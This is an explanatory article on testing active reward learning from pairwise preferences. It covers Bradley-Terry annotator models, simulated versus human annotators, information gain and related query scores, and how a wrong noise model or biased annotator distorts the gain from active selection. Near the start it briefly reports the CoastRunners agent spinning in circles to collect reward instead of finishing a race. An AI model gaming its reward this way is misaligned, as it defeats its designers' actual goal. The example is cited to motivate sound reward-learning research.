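# Simulated and Real Annotators in Tests of Active Reward Learning

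## How active reward learning is tested, and why the annotator is usually simulated

Active reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods for working out what someone wants from a small number of well-chosen questions. A program, called the learner, asks which of two behaviours or texts is better. It uses the answers to build a reward function, which scores each behaviour by how good it is. A robot or language model can then be trained to get high scores. The method is "active" because the learner chooses the questions whose answers it predicts will be most informative, instead of drawing them at random. Answering questions takes people's time, so a method that needs half as many answers is useful.

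Whether active methods reduce the number of answers a learner needs has to be tested by experiment. In most of these experiments, a second program answers in place of a person, using a reward function that the experimenters wrote beforehand.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Researchers turned to comparisons because reward functions written by hand tend to go wrong. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that collected the most reward in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by spinning in a circle, on fire and crashing into other boats, instead of finishing the race. Learning from demonstrations avoids this problem, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine,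 and the machine struggles to outperform its demonstrator. The survey traces the comparison-based approach to two independent papers from 2011. This approach later became a standard part of training language models.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to pick up plates from a kitchen table. Households differ in how far they want the robot to stay from obstacles and how fast they want it to move, so the robot has to ask. For example, it could show the owner two paths, a quick one that passes close to a vase and a slower one that stays well clear of it, and have the owner pick one. Each such question is a *query*, and the person, program or AI model that answers it is the *annotator*. The robot assumes that the owner's reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance and speed, and it has to learn the weights.

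One answer does not settle them, because annotators make mistakes, above all when the options are nearly as good as each other. The learner therefore needs a model of how answers depend on rewards. The usual one is the *Boltzmann-rational* annotator, who picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). For two options with rewards R1 and R2 this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

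P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R1 − R2)))

The number β, the *rationality coefficient*, sets how reliably the annotator picks the better option. With a reward difference of 1 the formula gives:

| β | Probability of picking the better option | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 269 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 1 |

At β = 0, the annotator picks either option with equal probability. As β approaches infinity, the annotator approaches a *noiseless oracle*, which always picks the option with the higher reward.

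A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) set β to 7 in their simulations and got roughly 5–15% mistaken answers on each task, even though β = 7 sounds close to perfect. The formula gives 10% errors at β = 7 when the two rewards differ by about 0.31, so many of their pairs must have had similar rewards.

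Bıyık and colleagues leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, and describe the model as supported by neuroscience and psychology. They also say that the model's accuracy limits their method. Newer work extends the formula. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives every feature its own β on every query, so the robot can represent a person who, for example, attends to speed but hardly notices distance.

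### The loop, with and without active selection

The learner starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions, each defined by a set of weights. It then repeatedly chooses a query, receives an answer, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The new probability of any set of weights is proportional to its old probability times the probability that an annotator with those weights would have given that answer.

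The assumed β determines how much the learner trusts each answer. Suppose the robot from the earlier example believes its owner is either cautious or hurried, with equal probability. The wide path is worth 1 more than the quick path to a cautious owner and 1 less to a hurried one. The owner picks the wide path. If the robot assumes β = 1, its belief that the owner is cautious rises from 50% to 73%, and a second answer of the same kind raises it to 88%. If it assumes β = 7, the first answer alone raises it to 99.9%.

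The active and random versions of a learner differ only in how they choose the query. Zhou and Biyik write both as the same algorithm with one line changed. Random querying takes a random pair from a pool of unlabelled pairs. Active querying looks for the pair that scores highest on an *acquisition function*. One common choice is *information gain*, the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward once the query is answered, computed under the learner's assumed noise model. Another is *disagreement sampling*, which picks the queries on which several learned reward models differ most.

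The *active gain* is the result with active selection minus the result with random selection, for the same learner, budget and annotators. A method's overall performance is a poor guide to its active gain, as Zhou and Biyik's results show. They tested five ways of representing a neural network's uncertainty, each with queries chosen by information gain and with random queries, and scored every run by the normalised area under its learning curve. Their new method, PreferenceEKF, was one of the two best overall, yet active selection added only 0.01 to its score (p = 0.077), and they conclude that it did no better than the same method with random queries. An ensemble of five networks gained 0.12 from active selection, by far the largest gain of the five, but still scored 0.05 below PreferenceEKF. For a method based on dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, the active gain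 was −0.02.

### The standard simulated test

Experimenters usually start with a task whose reward function they know. They hide this function from the learner but give it to a *simulated annotator*, a program that uses it to answer the learner's queries. Then they plot the learner's performance against the number of queries, with one curve for active selection and another for random selection or a rival method.

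Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 sets of true weights at random and ran the loop for each in four simulated environments, including a car in traffic and a robot reaching past obstacles. The learner chose from 500,000 candidate queries. They measured alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the learner's sampled weights and the true weights, where 1 means perfect recovery. Zhou and Biyik used 12 robotics and maze tasks, with a pool of 150,000 pairs for each, and allowed 60 queries after 8 warm-up answers. They scored the learned reward by the probability it gave to the answers on 3,000 held-out comparisons. A third measure is the behaviour of an agent trained on the learned reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, divides that agent's return by the return of an agent trained on the true reward.

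On such a plot, the vertical distance between the curves at a given budget is the active gain, and the horizontal distance at a given level of performance is the number of queries saved. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports the horizontal distance. To reach 10% error in predicting simulated preferences, random querying needed about 958 queries, information gain needed 563, and a variant designed for close comparisons needed 413. Compared with random querying, information gain saved 41% of the queries and the variant saved 57%.

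Both readings depend on what the experimenters measure. In that same study, information gain did worse than random querying on the easiest comparisons, those with a large reward gap. When Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the rewards that their five active learners had found, the agents performed about equally well, although the rewards had received quite different scores.

### Why researchers simulate

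Researchers give practical reasons for simulating annotators. Lee and colleagues call real human input "prohibitive" for a benchmark, because nobody can evaluate candidate algorithms quickly with it. A simulated annotator answers at once. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, mention the cost and complexity of user studies. They value synthetic answers because these allow "many cheap experiments" and fair, systematic comparisons between methods. Muslimani and Taylor describe the simulated setting as efficient and controlled. All three groups also want tests that go beyond an ideal annotator, and the last two ask for tests with real people.

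A simulated experiment can use far more answers than would be practical to collect from people. The main comparison by Zhou and Biyik covers five methods in two versions each, on 12 tasks with 12 random seeds. That makes 1,440 runs and, at 60 queries a run, 86,400 answers. In Muslimani and Taylor's study with people, a session lasted 1 to 1.5 hours and the budget was 40 or 48 answers for each of two methods. Even at the larger budget, which gives 96 answers a session, collecting 86,400 answers would take 900 sessions.

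Repeatability is just as important for measuring how much a learner gains by choosing its queries actively rather than at random. With a simulated annotator, experimenters can run the active and random learners on the same task, with the same seed and hidden reward, as often as they like. A person who has answered 60 queries for one learner will be practiced, tired, or both when they start answering for the other.

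Simulation also provides a known reward to score methods against. Lee and colleagues note that the true return can be measured in a simulation, whereas nobody has access to the reward function inside a person's head. But a known reward exists only for tasks where somebody has already managed to write it down, and those tasks need human answers least. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues therefore want synthetic feedback to be a core part of any evaluation, but not all of it.

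### Three kinds of simulated annotator

"Simulated annotator" covers at least three different things, and papers often run them together.

The simplest simulated annotator is the noiseless oracle, which never makes mistakes. According to Lee and colleagues, the best-known earlier papers on preference-based deep reinforcement learning tested their methods with it. The learner usually fits a Bradley-Terry model, in which the annotator sometimes makes mistakes. Strictly speaking, even this simple set-up therefore contains a *misspecification*, a difference between the learner's model of the annotator and the way the annotator really answers.

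Another kind is the Boltzmann-rational annotator with the learner's own β. The program draws its answers from the same noise model that the learner assumes, which makes the test a *matched simulation*. Zhou and Biyik come close to the pure case, using one Bradley-Terry equation both to generate the answers and to fit the reward. A simulation can also be matched without the Boltzmann formula. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), the simulated people answered from a true reward plus Gaussian noise, in line with the paper's model of human answers, and the experiments compared active with random querying.

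The remaining kind of annotator has some other noise, which the learner does not model. One annotator defined by Lee and colleagues flips the oracle's answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice is. The table below compares it with the other two and gives error rates calculated from the definitions.

| Simulated annotator | Errors at a reward difference of 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
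| Noiseless oracle | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 7 | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Oracle with 10% random flips | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Two of these annotators make mistakes at nearly the same rate when the difference is 0.3, so a reader cannot tell from an average error rate which kind an experiment used. They differ in which pairs they get wrong. This matters especially for active selection, because an active learner chooses which pairs the annotator sees.

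The terms used for simulated annotators can obscure whether they make mistakes. Zhou and Biyik call their non-human annotator a "simulated oracle", which suggests perfect answers, but the answers they draw are noisy. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues write that synthetic feedback is "always reliable, consistent and fast", which describes a noiseless oracle but not an annotator that gets one answer in ten wrong. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) is clearer because it defines a deterministic oracle label separately from a noisy label with five kinds of disturbance taken from B-Pref.

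### How often people take part

Tests with people are less rare than this might suggest. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 were "validated with non-author human participants". This figure sounds widely applicable but needs some care. It comes from a survey in an earlier paper by Muslimani and Taylor.

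The count covered 45 preference-learning studies, found through keyword searches on Google and among papers that cited popular works in the field. It excluded work on language models and other foundation models, preprint-only papers, and purely theoretical work. The figure therefore describes mostly robotics and control, and doesn't cover how people test reward models for chatbots. A study counted as having human users if anyone other than its authors took part as a user.

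Their list has 22 entries marked yes (49%) and 23 marked no (51%). Metcalf and colleagues (2023) appears under both headings, but the bibliography has only one work matching that citation. Counting it once, as a yes, gives 22 out of 44, or exactly half. The list therefore doesn't support a more precise figure than "about half".

The tests with human participants were mostly small. The number of participants is given for 18 of the 22 studies, with a median of 19 and a range from 4 to 143. Muslimani and Taylor found that only 41% of the studies with human participants included non-experts, which is about nine papers, or a fifth of the whole sample.

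Studies with real annotators provide even less evidence on the gain from active querying, because a study can involve people without comparing active and random queries. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people answered 150 queries in each environment, but an active algorithm generated all the queries. Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot, but they compared information gain with an older acquisition function, not with random queries. Muslimani and Taylor's own study would count as a yes in their survey, but all the queries its 16 participants answered were sampled uniformly at random.

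## Why a matched simulated annotator favours active selection

In a matched simulation, the learner uses the annotator's own noise model to estimate which query would be most informative. Its estimates of how informative an answer will be are therefore correct on average, which is unlikely with a real person. Random selection makes no such estimates, so it benefits much less from the match. How much an active learner relies on the noise model depends on its acquisition function.

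### Scoring a query

In the household robot example, suppose the owner is equally likely to be cautious or hurried, and the robot can ask one of two queries. Query A compares a wide path with a quick one, and the wide path is worth 2 more to a cautious owner and 2 less to a hurried one. Query B compares two paths that barely differ, so the wider one is worth only 0.2 more to a cautious owner and 0.2 less to a hurried one. At β = 1, a cautious owner picks the wider path with probability 0.88 in query A and 0.55 in query B, while a hurried owner picks it with probability 0.12 in query A and 0.45 in query B.

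The simplest score is *predictive entropy*, which measures how unsure the learner is about the answer. If the answer goes one way with probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5. The robot doesn't know which owner it has, so it averages over the two and gets p = 0.5 for both queries. Both therefore score 1 bit, although the robot would learn a good deal from an answer to A and almost nothing from an answer to B.

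*Volume removal*, long a popular method in robotics, starts from the Bayesian update. Multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that it gave to the answer shrinks the total weight, and volume removal looks for the query with the largest expected shrinkage, before the learner rescales the weights to add up to 1. The score comes to

1 − Σ P(answer)²

where P(answer) is the learner's average prediction and the sum runs over the possible answers. Both queries score 0.5. Suppose the owner picks the wider path. After query A, the weights of the two hypotheses fall from 0.5 each to 0.44 and 0.06. After query B, they fall to 0.275 and 0.225. Half the weight has gone either way, but after B both hypotheses have lost about the same amount, and rescaling leaves them at 0.55 and 0.45, close to where they began.

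Bıyık and colleagues proved that the worst possible query, one that shows the same trajectory K times, gets the maximum score. With K options, the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, because K probabilities that add up to 1 have squares that add up to at least 1/K. Identical options reach this maximum because each has probability 1/K whatever the owner wants. In a milder example, a robot that considers all speeds from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely asks whether to move at 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, which nobody can answer. They attribute the method's practical success to imperfect optimisation, because the search tends to get stuck at other queries, which can be better than the highest-scoring one.

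Disagreement sampling needs several reward models, usually neural networks trained from different starting points. If the two hypotheses stand in for two models, their predictions for query A are 0.88 and 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.38. For query B the standard deviation is 0.05, so the method chooses A. The models favour different options in both queries, so the method chooses A only because of the sizes of the predicted probabilities, which come from the Bradley-Terry formula.

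Information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward, has a second form that is easier to compute and interpret:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)]

The two forms are equal because an answer gives as much information about the reward, on average, as the reward would give about the answer. H(answer) is the predictive entropy. E[H(answer | reward)] is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner already knew the reward, which is the annotator's own noise. In query A, either kind of owner would pick the unexpected path 12% of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty. In query B, 0.993 bits remain. Subtracting these from the 1 bit of predictive entropy for each query gives 0.47 bits for A and 0.007 bits for B.

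| Score | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disagreement (standard deviation of predictions) | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Information gain | 0.47 bits | 0.007 bits |

The information gain from one answer to A is about 66 times that from one answer to B. Bıyık and colleagues describe the two terms in information gain as the robot's uncertainty and the human's, so a good query is one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily. A query that shows identical trajectories now scores zero, the lowest possible value.

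Disagreement sampling often roughly approximates information gain. When the average prediction is near 50% and the models differ only slightly, information gain is about 2.9 times the variance of their predictions. For query B that gives 0.05² × 2.9, or 0.007 again.

### The ranking is only as good as the noise model

The learner computes E[H(answer | reward)] from its assumed noise model before the annotator answers. If the annotator's real noise differs from that model, the real value of each query differs from its computed score. A wrong β distorts the scores, and a wrong formula for the noise can change how the queries rank.

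If the owner actually answers like the oracle with 10% random flips, the leftover uncertainty is 0.47 bits for both queries, so each answer carries 0.53 bits and A has no advantage. A learner that still assumed β = 1 would keep avoiding B. If it did ask B, the answer would be right nine times in ten, but the learner would raise its belief to only 55%. The queries also tie for a noiseless oracle, at 1 bit each, because there is no leftover uncertainty to subtract and information gain equals predictive entropy.

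The order can also reverse. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people answer unreliably both when two options are nearly identical and when they are too different to compare. Its model represents the options and the person's ideal as points in space. The person prefers the option nearer the ideal but misjudges distances, and the noise grows with the squared distance from the ideal.

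The table below applies their formula and the usual constant-noise formula to a person whose ideal is equally likely to be at +1 or −1 on a line. The noise levels were chosen for this table so that the two models agree in the middle row.

| Positions of the two options | Information gain, constant noise | Information gain, noise that grows with distance |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.007 bits | 0.05 bits |
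| +1 and −1 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| +10 and −10 | 1.00 bits | 0.05 bits |

A learner that assumes constant noise picks the widest pair and calculates that the answer will provide one bit of information. If the person's noise grows with distance, the answer provides only 0.05 bits, while a random choice among the three pairs would average 0.19 bits. In a matched simulation, where the annotator's noise is constant as the learner assumes, the same learner would easily have beaten random selection.

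### Are near-ties good questions?

Researchers also disagree about which queries are informative when the noise model is right. Bıyık and colleagues treat near-ties as bad questions, whereas Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from the intuition that pairs with small reward differences are the most ambiguous and so the most worth asking about.

Bıyık and colleagues want to recover the reward weights, and an easy query can work well for that. Zhao and Jun instead want to predict the preferred option correctly for every pair in a pool, including near-ties. If no other pair in the pool gives information about a near-tied pair, the learner has to ask about that pair directly many times.

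Zhao and Jun analyse d unrelated pairs, all with a reward difference of 1 except one, whose difference is a small number ε. The number of answers needed to settle a pair scales with one over the square of its difference. A method that spreads its queries evenly, as random selection roughly does, therefore needs about d/ε² answers in total. Their active method stops asking about the easy pairs once it has settled them, so it needs only about d + 1/ε². With 20 pairs and ε = 0.1, the totals are 2,000 and 120 answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

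The saving is real for a simulated annotator, but about 100 of those 120 answers are to the same question. At a reward difference of 0.1, a Boltzmann-rational annotator with β = 1 picks the better option 52.5% of the time, and the learner can only detect such a small bias by averaging many independent answers. A program can supply them indefinitely, but a person who sees the same pair for the fiftieth time will probably repeat their earlier answer or stop taking part.

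### What a match guarantees

When the simulated annotator is a complete match, active selection does at least as well as random selection on the next query, on average. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't need an experiment to show it. Each information-gain score is then the true average drop in uncertainty. A random pick achieves the pool's average score on average, while active selection picks the highest score, which is never lower than the average. If half the pool resembles query A and half resembles query B, the first random query gains 0.24 bits on average and the first active query gains 0.47.

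There is no such guarantee over a whole session, because always taking the best next query can lead to a poor sequence. Bıyık and colleagues (2019) claimed that this greedy strategy comes provably close to the best possible sequence. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) wrote that information gain has no such theoretical guarantee. It lacks adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns that has to hold even when each query depends on earlier answers. Active selection may therefore do worse than expected in a matched simulation, even though the setup favours it.

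Those odds depend on several conditions that a match supplies and a real annotator may not. Random selection needs all of them less.

With a matched simulated annotator, the true reward is among the learner's hypotheses. Zhao and Jun call this the realizable setting, meaning that some set of weights gives exactly the right answer probabilities for every pair. A real owner might also care about how noisy the robot is, which no combination of distance and speed can express. This affects random selection too, since it fits the same reward function, but its queries are a fair sample of the pool, so with enough answers the learner finds the best compromise for the pool as a whole. With active selection, the learner finds a compromise for the unusual queries it chose, which may fit the rest of the pool badly.

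The noise must also occur where the learner's noise model predicts it. Both versions of a learner use this model to interpret answers, so a wrong model hurts both. The active version also uses it to choose queries, and can end up favouring those on which the model is most wrong.

Another assumption, made in the journal article by Bıyık and colleagues, is that answers are independent, each depending only on the current query and the reward weights. This means annotators do not remember earlier questions, get tired or change their minds. If they do get tired, random selection spreads the effect over easy and hard queries alike, whereas active selection tends to ask different kinds of questions early and late. In an approximation by Nadagouda and colleagues, for example, the best distance between the two options shrinks along with the learner's remaining uncertainty, so the finest comparisons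 come last, when a person is most tired.

Finally, the learner's uncertainty has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability should occur. A learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly, with the right noise model and the right starting distribution, is calibrated on average however it chooses its queries. Active selection, unlike random selection, uses this uncertainty to choose each query. The stopping rule that Bıyık and colleagues derived also depends on it, because the rule ends the session when no query's information gain exceeds its cost. They tuned the costs on 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others of the same kind.

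For learners that use confidence intervals instead of Bayes' rule, active selection can spoil calibration even when the simulated annotator matches the learner's model perfectly. The interval that Zhao and Jun use is valid only if the choice of queries does not depend on earlier answers. Their main algorithm therefore repeats all the queries after its active rounds and fits the final reward only to the new answers. Random selection does not need this repetition because its choices never depend on the answers.

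Researchers sometimes use random queries for this sort of reason. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) compares learners that assume a single reward function with learners that allow several. It uses random querying for this comparison because this method "does not introduce any bias in the query selection".

### Matched simulations with information gain

In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the annotator almost completely matches the learner's assumptions. The 100 true reward vectors were drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, over the same features that the learner used, and the simulated people answered according to the learner's choice model. The environments were the car, the reaching robot, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and an abstract linear system with a six-dimensional state.

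Information gain recovered the true weights faster than volume removal in all four environments, and again in the three where the test was repeated without a fixed list of candidate queries. These learning curves compare two active methods, so they do not measure the active gain.

Bıyık and colleagues also counted wrong answers, in which the simulated person chose the option with the lower true reward. The table gives the average number of wrong answers per run when the person had to choose one of the two options.

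| Environment | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Reaching | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Information gain led to 40% fewer mistakes than volume removal, averaged over the environments, but Bıyık and colleagues describe it as only "slightly better" than random querying. Avoiding mistakes is therefore unlikely to explain much of any advantage over random selection in these environments.

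They present the counts as evidence that information gain selects easier questions. For simulated people this is close to true by construction, because the chance of a mistake depends only on the reward difference, and information gain favours queries with large differences under the rewards the learner considers plausible. They tested separately, in a user study, whether such queries are easier for real people.

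### Letting the annotator answer "about equal"

The same simulations include a more forgiving kind of query, in which the annotator may decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues add a number δ, the smallest difference that the annotator can perceive, and define

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R2 − R1))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

with P(second) defined like P(first) but with the rewards swapped. At δ = 0 the "about equal" answer has probability zero and the model turns back into Bradley-Terry. They used δ = 1, which gives the following probabilities for the two example queries:

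| Query | Better option | Worse option | About equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (difference of 2) | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| B (difference of 0.2) | 31% | 23% | 46% |

The "about equal" option mostly replaces guesses. With information gain, wrong answers fell from an average of 3.3 per run to 1.4, and the simulated people chose "about equal" 8.3 times. With volume removal they chose it 11.1 times, another sign that this method tends to select near-ties. The option also stops identical trajectories from being the best query under volume removal, although information gain still learned faster in every environment.

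In the two-owner example, "about equal" gives the robot no information, because a cautious and a hurried owner are equally likely to say it. With many possible reward functions, the answer is informative because it rules out those that would make one option clearly better. When Bıyık and colleagues tested this by discarding the "about equal" answers, learning slowed in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks and hardly changed in the linear system.

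In a further test, each simulated person had their own δ, from 0 to 2, which the learner had to estimate. Learning was slower than with a known δ but still faster than when the person had to choose. This is a mild test of robustness, because the simulated people still answered by the formula that the learner assumed, and only the value of one parameter was unknown.

### The case for matched simulation

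Matched simulation is still a useful test, because an algorithm should at least work when its assumptions hold, and only a simulation lets experimenters ensure that they do. The algorithm can fail even with a correct noise model. Bıyık and colleagues, for example, approximate the learner's beliefs with 100 samples and choose queries one at a time, and either shortcut could have made their method fail.

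A matched test also helps to explain later failures. If a method beats random selection in a matched simulation but not with people, the most likely causes are the noise model and the other assumptions about the annotator. Without the matched result, the cause could just as well be a programming error.

Matched simulations are more reliable when they compare two active methods, because both methods use the correct noise model. The comparison is still slightly uneven. Volume removal uses the model only to predict answers, while information gain also uses it to estimate how noisy each answer will be, so a wrong model can harm information gain more.

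Negative results may be the most informative results of a matched simulation. Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF gained almost nothing from active selection even though the simulated annotator behaved just as the learner assumed, so an unrealistic annotator cannot easily explain the result.

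## What a wrong noise model does to query selection

A learner's model of an annotator can be wrong in two ways. It can use the wrong β, and so predict too few or too many mistakes, or it can omit a systematic bias, such as a habit of picking whichever path appears on the left. Either error can damage the learned reward. The active gain is the difference between active and random selection, so either error changes the gain only if it affects the two differently.

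### Assuming the wrong β

In query A from the previous section, the wide path is worth 2 more than the quick one to a cautious owner and 2 less to a hurried one. Suppose the robot still assumes β = 1, but the owner's real β is 0.25. A cautious owner then picks the wide path 62% of the time, instead of the 88% the robot expects. An answer carries about 0.04 bits of information, but the robot scores the query at 0.47 bits.

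The robot also gives the answers too much weight. With only two possible owners, its belief depends on the lead, which is how many more times the owner picked the wide path than the quick one. At a lead of two, it puts the probability that the owner is cautious at 98%, although the answers justify only 73%. If it always stopped asking once either path led by two, it would misjudge 27% of owners, while its model predicts 2%.

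Random selection has the same problem. The wrong β does not change the robot's first choice, since query B, whose paths differ by only 0.2, now gives less than 0.001 bits and A is still far better. But if half the pool resembles A and half resembles B, the first active query gains only 0.02 bits more than a random one, compared with 0.23 bits in the matched case.

The choice of query can itself go wrong later, when the robot has to decide which subject to ask about next. Suppose the wide path leads by two, and the robot can either repeat query A or ask a new query C, about whether the owner minds noise. The robot has no information yet about that preference, and the reward difference in C is only 1.

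| Next query | Information gain the robot calculates (β = 1) | Real information gain (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| A again | 0.038 bits | 0.034 bits |
| C | 0.160 bits | 0.011 bits |

The robot asks C because it is already fairly sure whether the owner is cautious. The answer gives a third as much information as another answer to A would. Choosing between A and C by coin toss would gain 0.023 bits on average, so active selection does worse than random selection here, purely because β is wrong.

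### When the reward's scale absorbs the error

A wrong β often does less harm than this. If the learner can choose the scale of its rewards, it can keep β = 1, shrink every reward to a quarter of its size, and predict this owner's answers correctly. Shrinking the rewards doesn't change the ranking of the options or the best behaviour.

The robot in the example cannot do this, because both of its hypotheses fix the reward difference at 2. Real experiments often fix the scale too. Bıyık and colleagues, for instance, took all their reward weights from the unit sphere.

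Even fitting the scale corrects only part of the error. The learner needs answers to estimate the scale, and until it has enough of them, it selects queries using the wrong one. With a budget of a few dozen queries, this could last for much of the session.

A single scale also cannot account for a β that varies from query to query. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who take in only some of the relevant evidence, so each query has its own β and its own default answer. If β is zero for a query, the answers reveal nothing about which option is better, although they may look like ordinary noisy answers. A learner that assumes one β for all queries could rate such a query highly and keep asking similar ones, whereas random selection would ask them only as often as they occur in the pool.

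Some methods deliberately use β to guide query selection. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot first watches demonstrations and works out which features the person taught reliably. It includes this in its starting beliefs, so that choosing queries by information gain focuses them on the remaining features. This should help more when the robot judges reliability well, but a misjudgement would focus its queries on the wrong features.

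### The cost of overestimating people

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much a wrong β harms reward learning. Their simulated annotators gave feedback on movement across a 10 × 10 grid with tiles in four colours, where the reward gave each colour a value. The vector of four values always had length 1, so rescaling the reward could not compensate for a wrong β. The feedback was comparisons, demonstrations or emergency stops, in which the annotator chose when to halt a robot on its planned path.

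The learner received five pieces of feedback, all on random queries. One version assumed β = 1, and another was given the true β. A third estimated β beforehand, in a calibration phase where the annotator gave feedback five times on each of four known reward functions. The score was regret, which is 0 for behaviour as good as the true reward would produce and 1 for random behaviour.

With very noisy annotators, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true β. Assuming too low a β did much less harm than assuming too high a one. In query A, a cautious owner wrongly picks the quick path with probability 0.38 if β is 0.25, 0.12 if it is 1, and about two in a billion if it is 10. After one such mistake, a robot that assumes β = 10 therefore almost rules out that the owner is cautious, while a robot that assumes too low a β is only less sure than it could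 be.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that it is better to guess too low when no good estimate of β is available. But this advice depends on the measure. Guessing too low did reduce accuracy when they scored the colour values themselves by squared error, instead of the behaviour that followed from them.

A fitted β can also make up for some systematic biases. One simulated annotator was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments when producing demonstrations. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases, though the standard errors were around 0.1. Fitting β did not help with annotators who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next.

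These experiments used random queries, so they show how a wrong β affects the interpretation of answers, a step that active and random selection share. In a further test, Ghosal and colleagues let the learner choose the kind of feedback with the highest information gain. They set β separately for choosing queries and for interpreting answers, using either the correct or the default value for each.

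In one setting, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct β to choose queries was particularly important there, because the default treated all three as equally reliable when comparisons were by far the most reliable. In another setting, the default was 10 and the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The learner still mostly chose demonstrations, which were the most reliable, but it gave them far too much weight, so the β used for interpretation mattered more.

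The first kind of damage is specific to active selection, but the second would also affect random selection. None of these comparisons included a learner that chose its feedback at random, so they do not measure how much active selection improves on random selection.

The same applies to their user study. Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on screen. Demonstrations were designed to be hard, with the marker moving six steps a second and continuing to slide if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and a count of the steps spent on each colour. The learner fitted β on four of the reward functions and was scored on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

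| Feedback | Fitted β against β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no significant difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | better | 0.0001 |

Fitting β made the clearest difference when the learner could choose, which agrees with the simulations. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials came from only seven people. With comparisons alone, the feedback most active reward learning uses, people answered almost perfectly and β hardly mattered.

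### Errors that stop cancelling out

Systematic bias raises a different problem, because it can cancel out over a random sample of queries but can remain in a selected one. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for this in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. They compare AI judges' answers with people's, but the same math applies to any annotator who departs from the learner's model.

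For each query, let δ be the annotator's real probability of picking the first option minus the probability the learner's model gives under the true reward. Let X be the first option's features minus the second's. When the learner fits its weights, each answer pushes them by X multiplied by the difference between the answer (1 for the first option, 0 for the second) and the predicted probability. At the true weights, the average push from a query is therefore δX. If these pushes average to zero over all the queries, the fit stays at the true weights.

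Now let ω be the share of a query under active selection divided by its share under random sampling. An average over the active queries is the same as an average over random ones in which each query counts ω times. The net push under active selection is then the random average of ωδX. Splitting ω into 1 and (ω − 1) gives

net error (active) = net error (random) + average over random queries of (ω − 1)δX

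The last term is the covariance between how strongly active selection favours a query and the error in that query's answers. It is zero if the two are unrelated.

Suppose half the household robot's queries have a vase in view and half have a clock. With the vase in view, the owner picks the wide path 10 percentage points more often than the true reward implies, and with the clock in view 10 points less often. For simplicity, X is 1 in every query. Under random sampling the errors cancel:

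0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0

If 90% of the active learner's queries show the vase, they no longer do:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.08

The formula gives the same result. Since ω is 1.8 for vase queries and 0.2 for clock queries, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) × (−0.1) = 0.08.

If the true weight is 1, the owner should pick the wide path 73% of the time. A random learner observes that average, so it recovers the correct weight. The active learner observes 81% and converges to a weight of 1.46. More answers don't help, because every batch has the same mix of queries.

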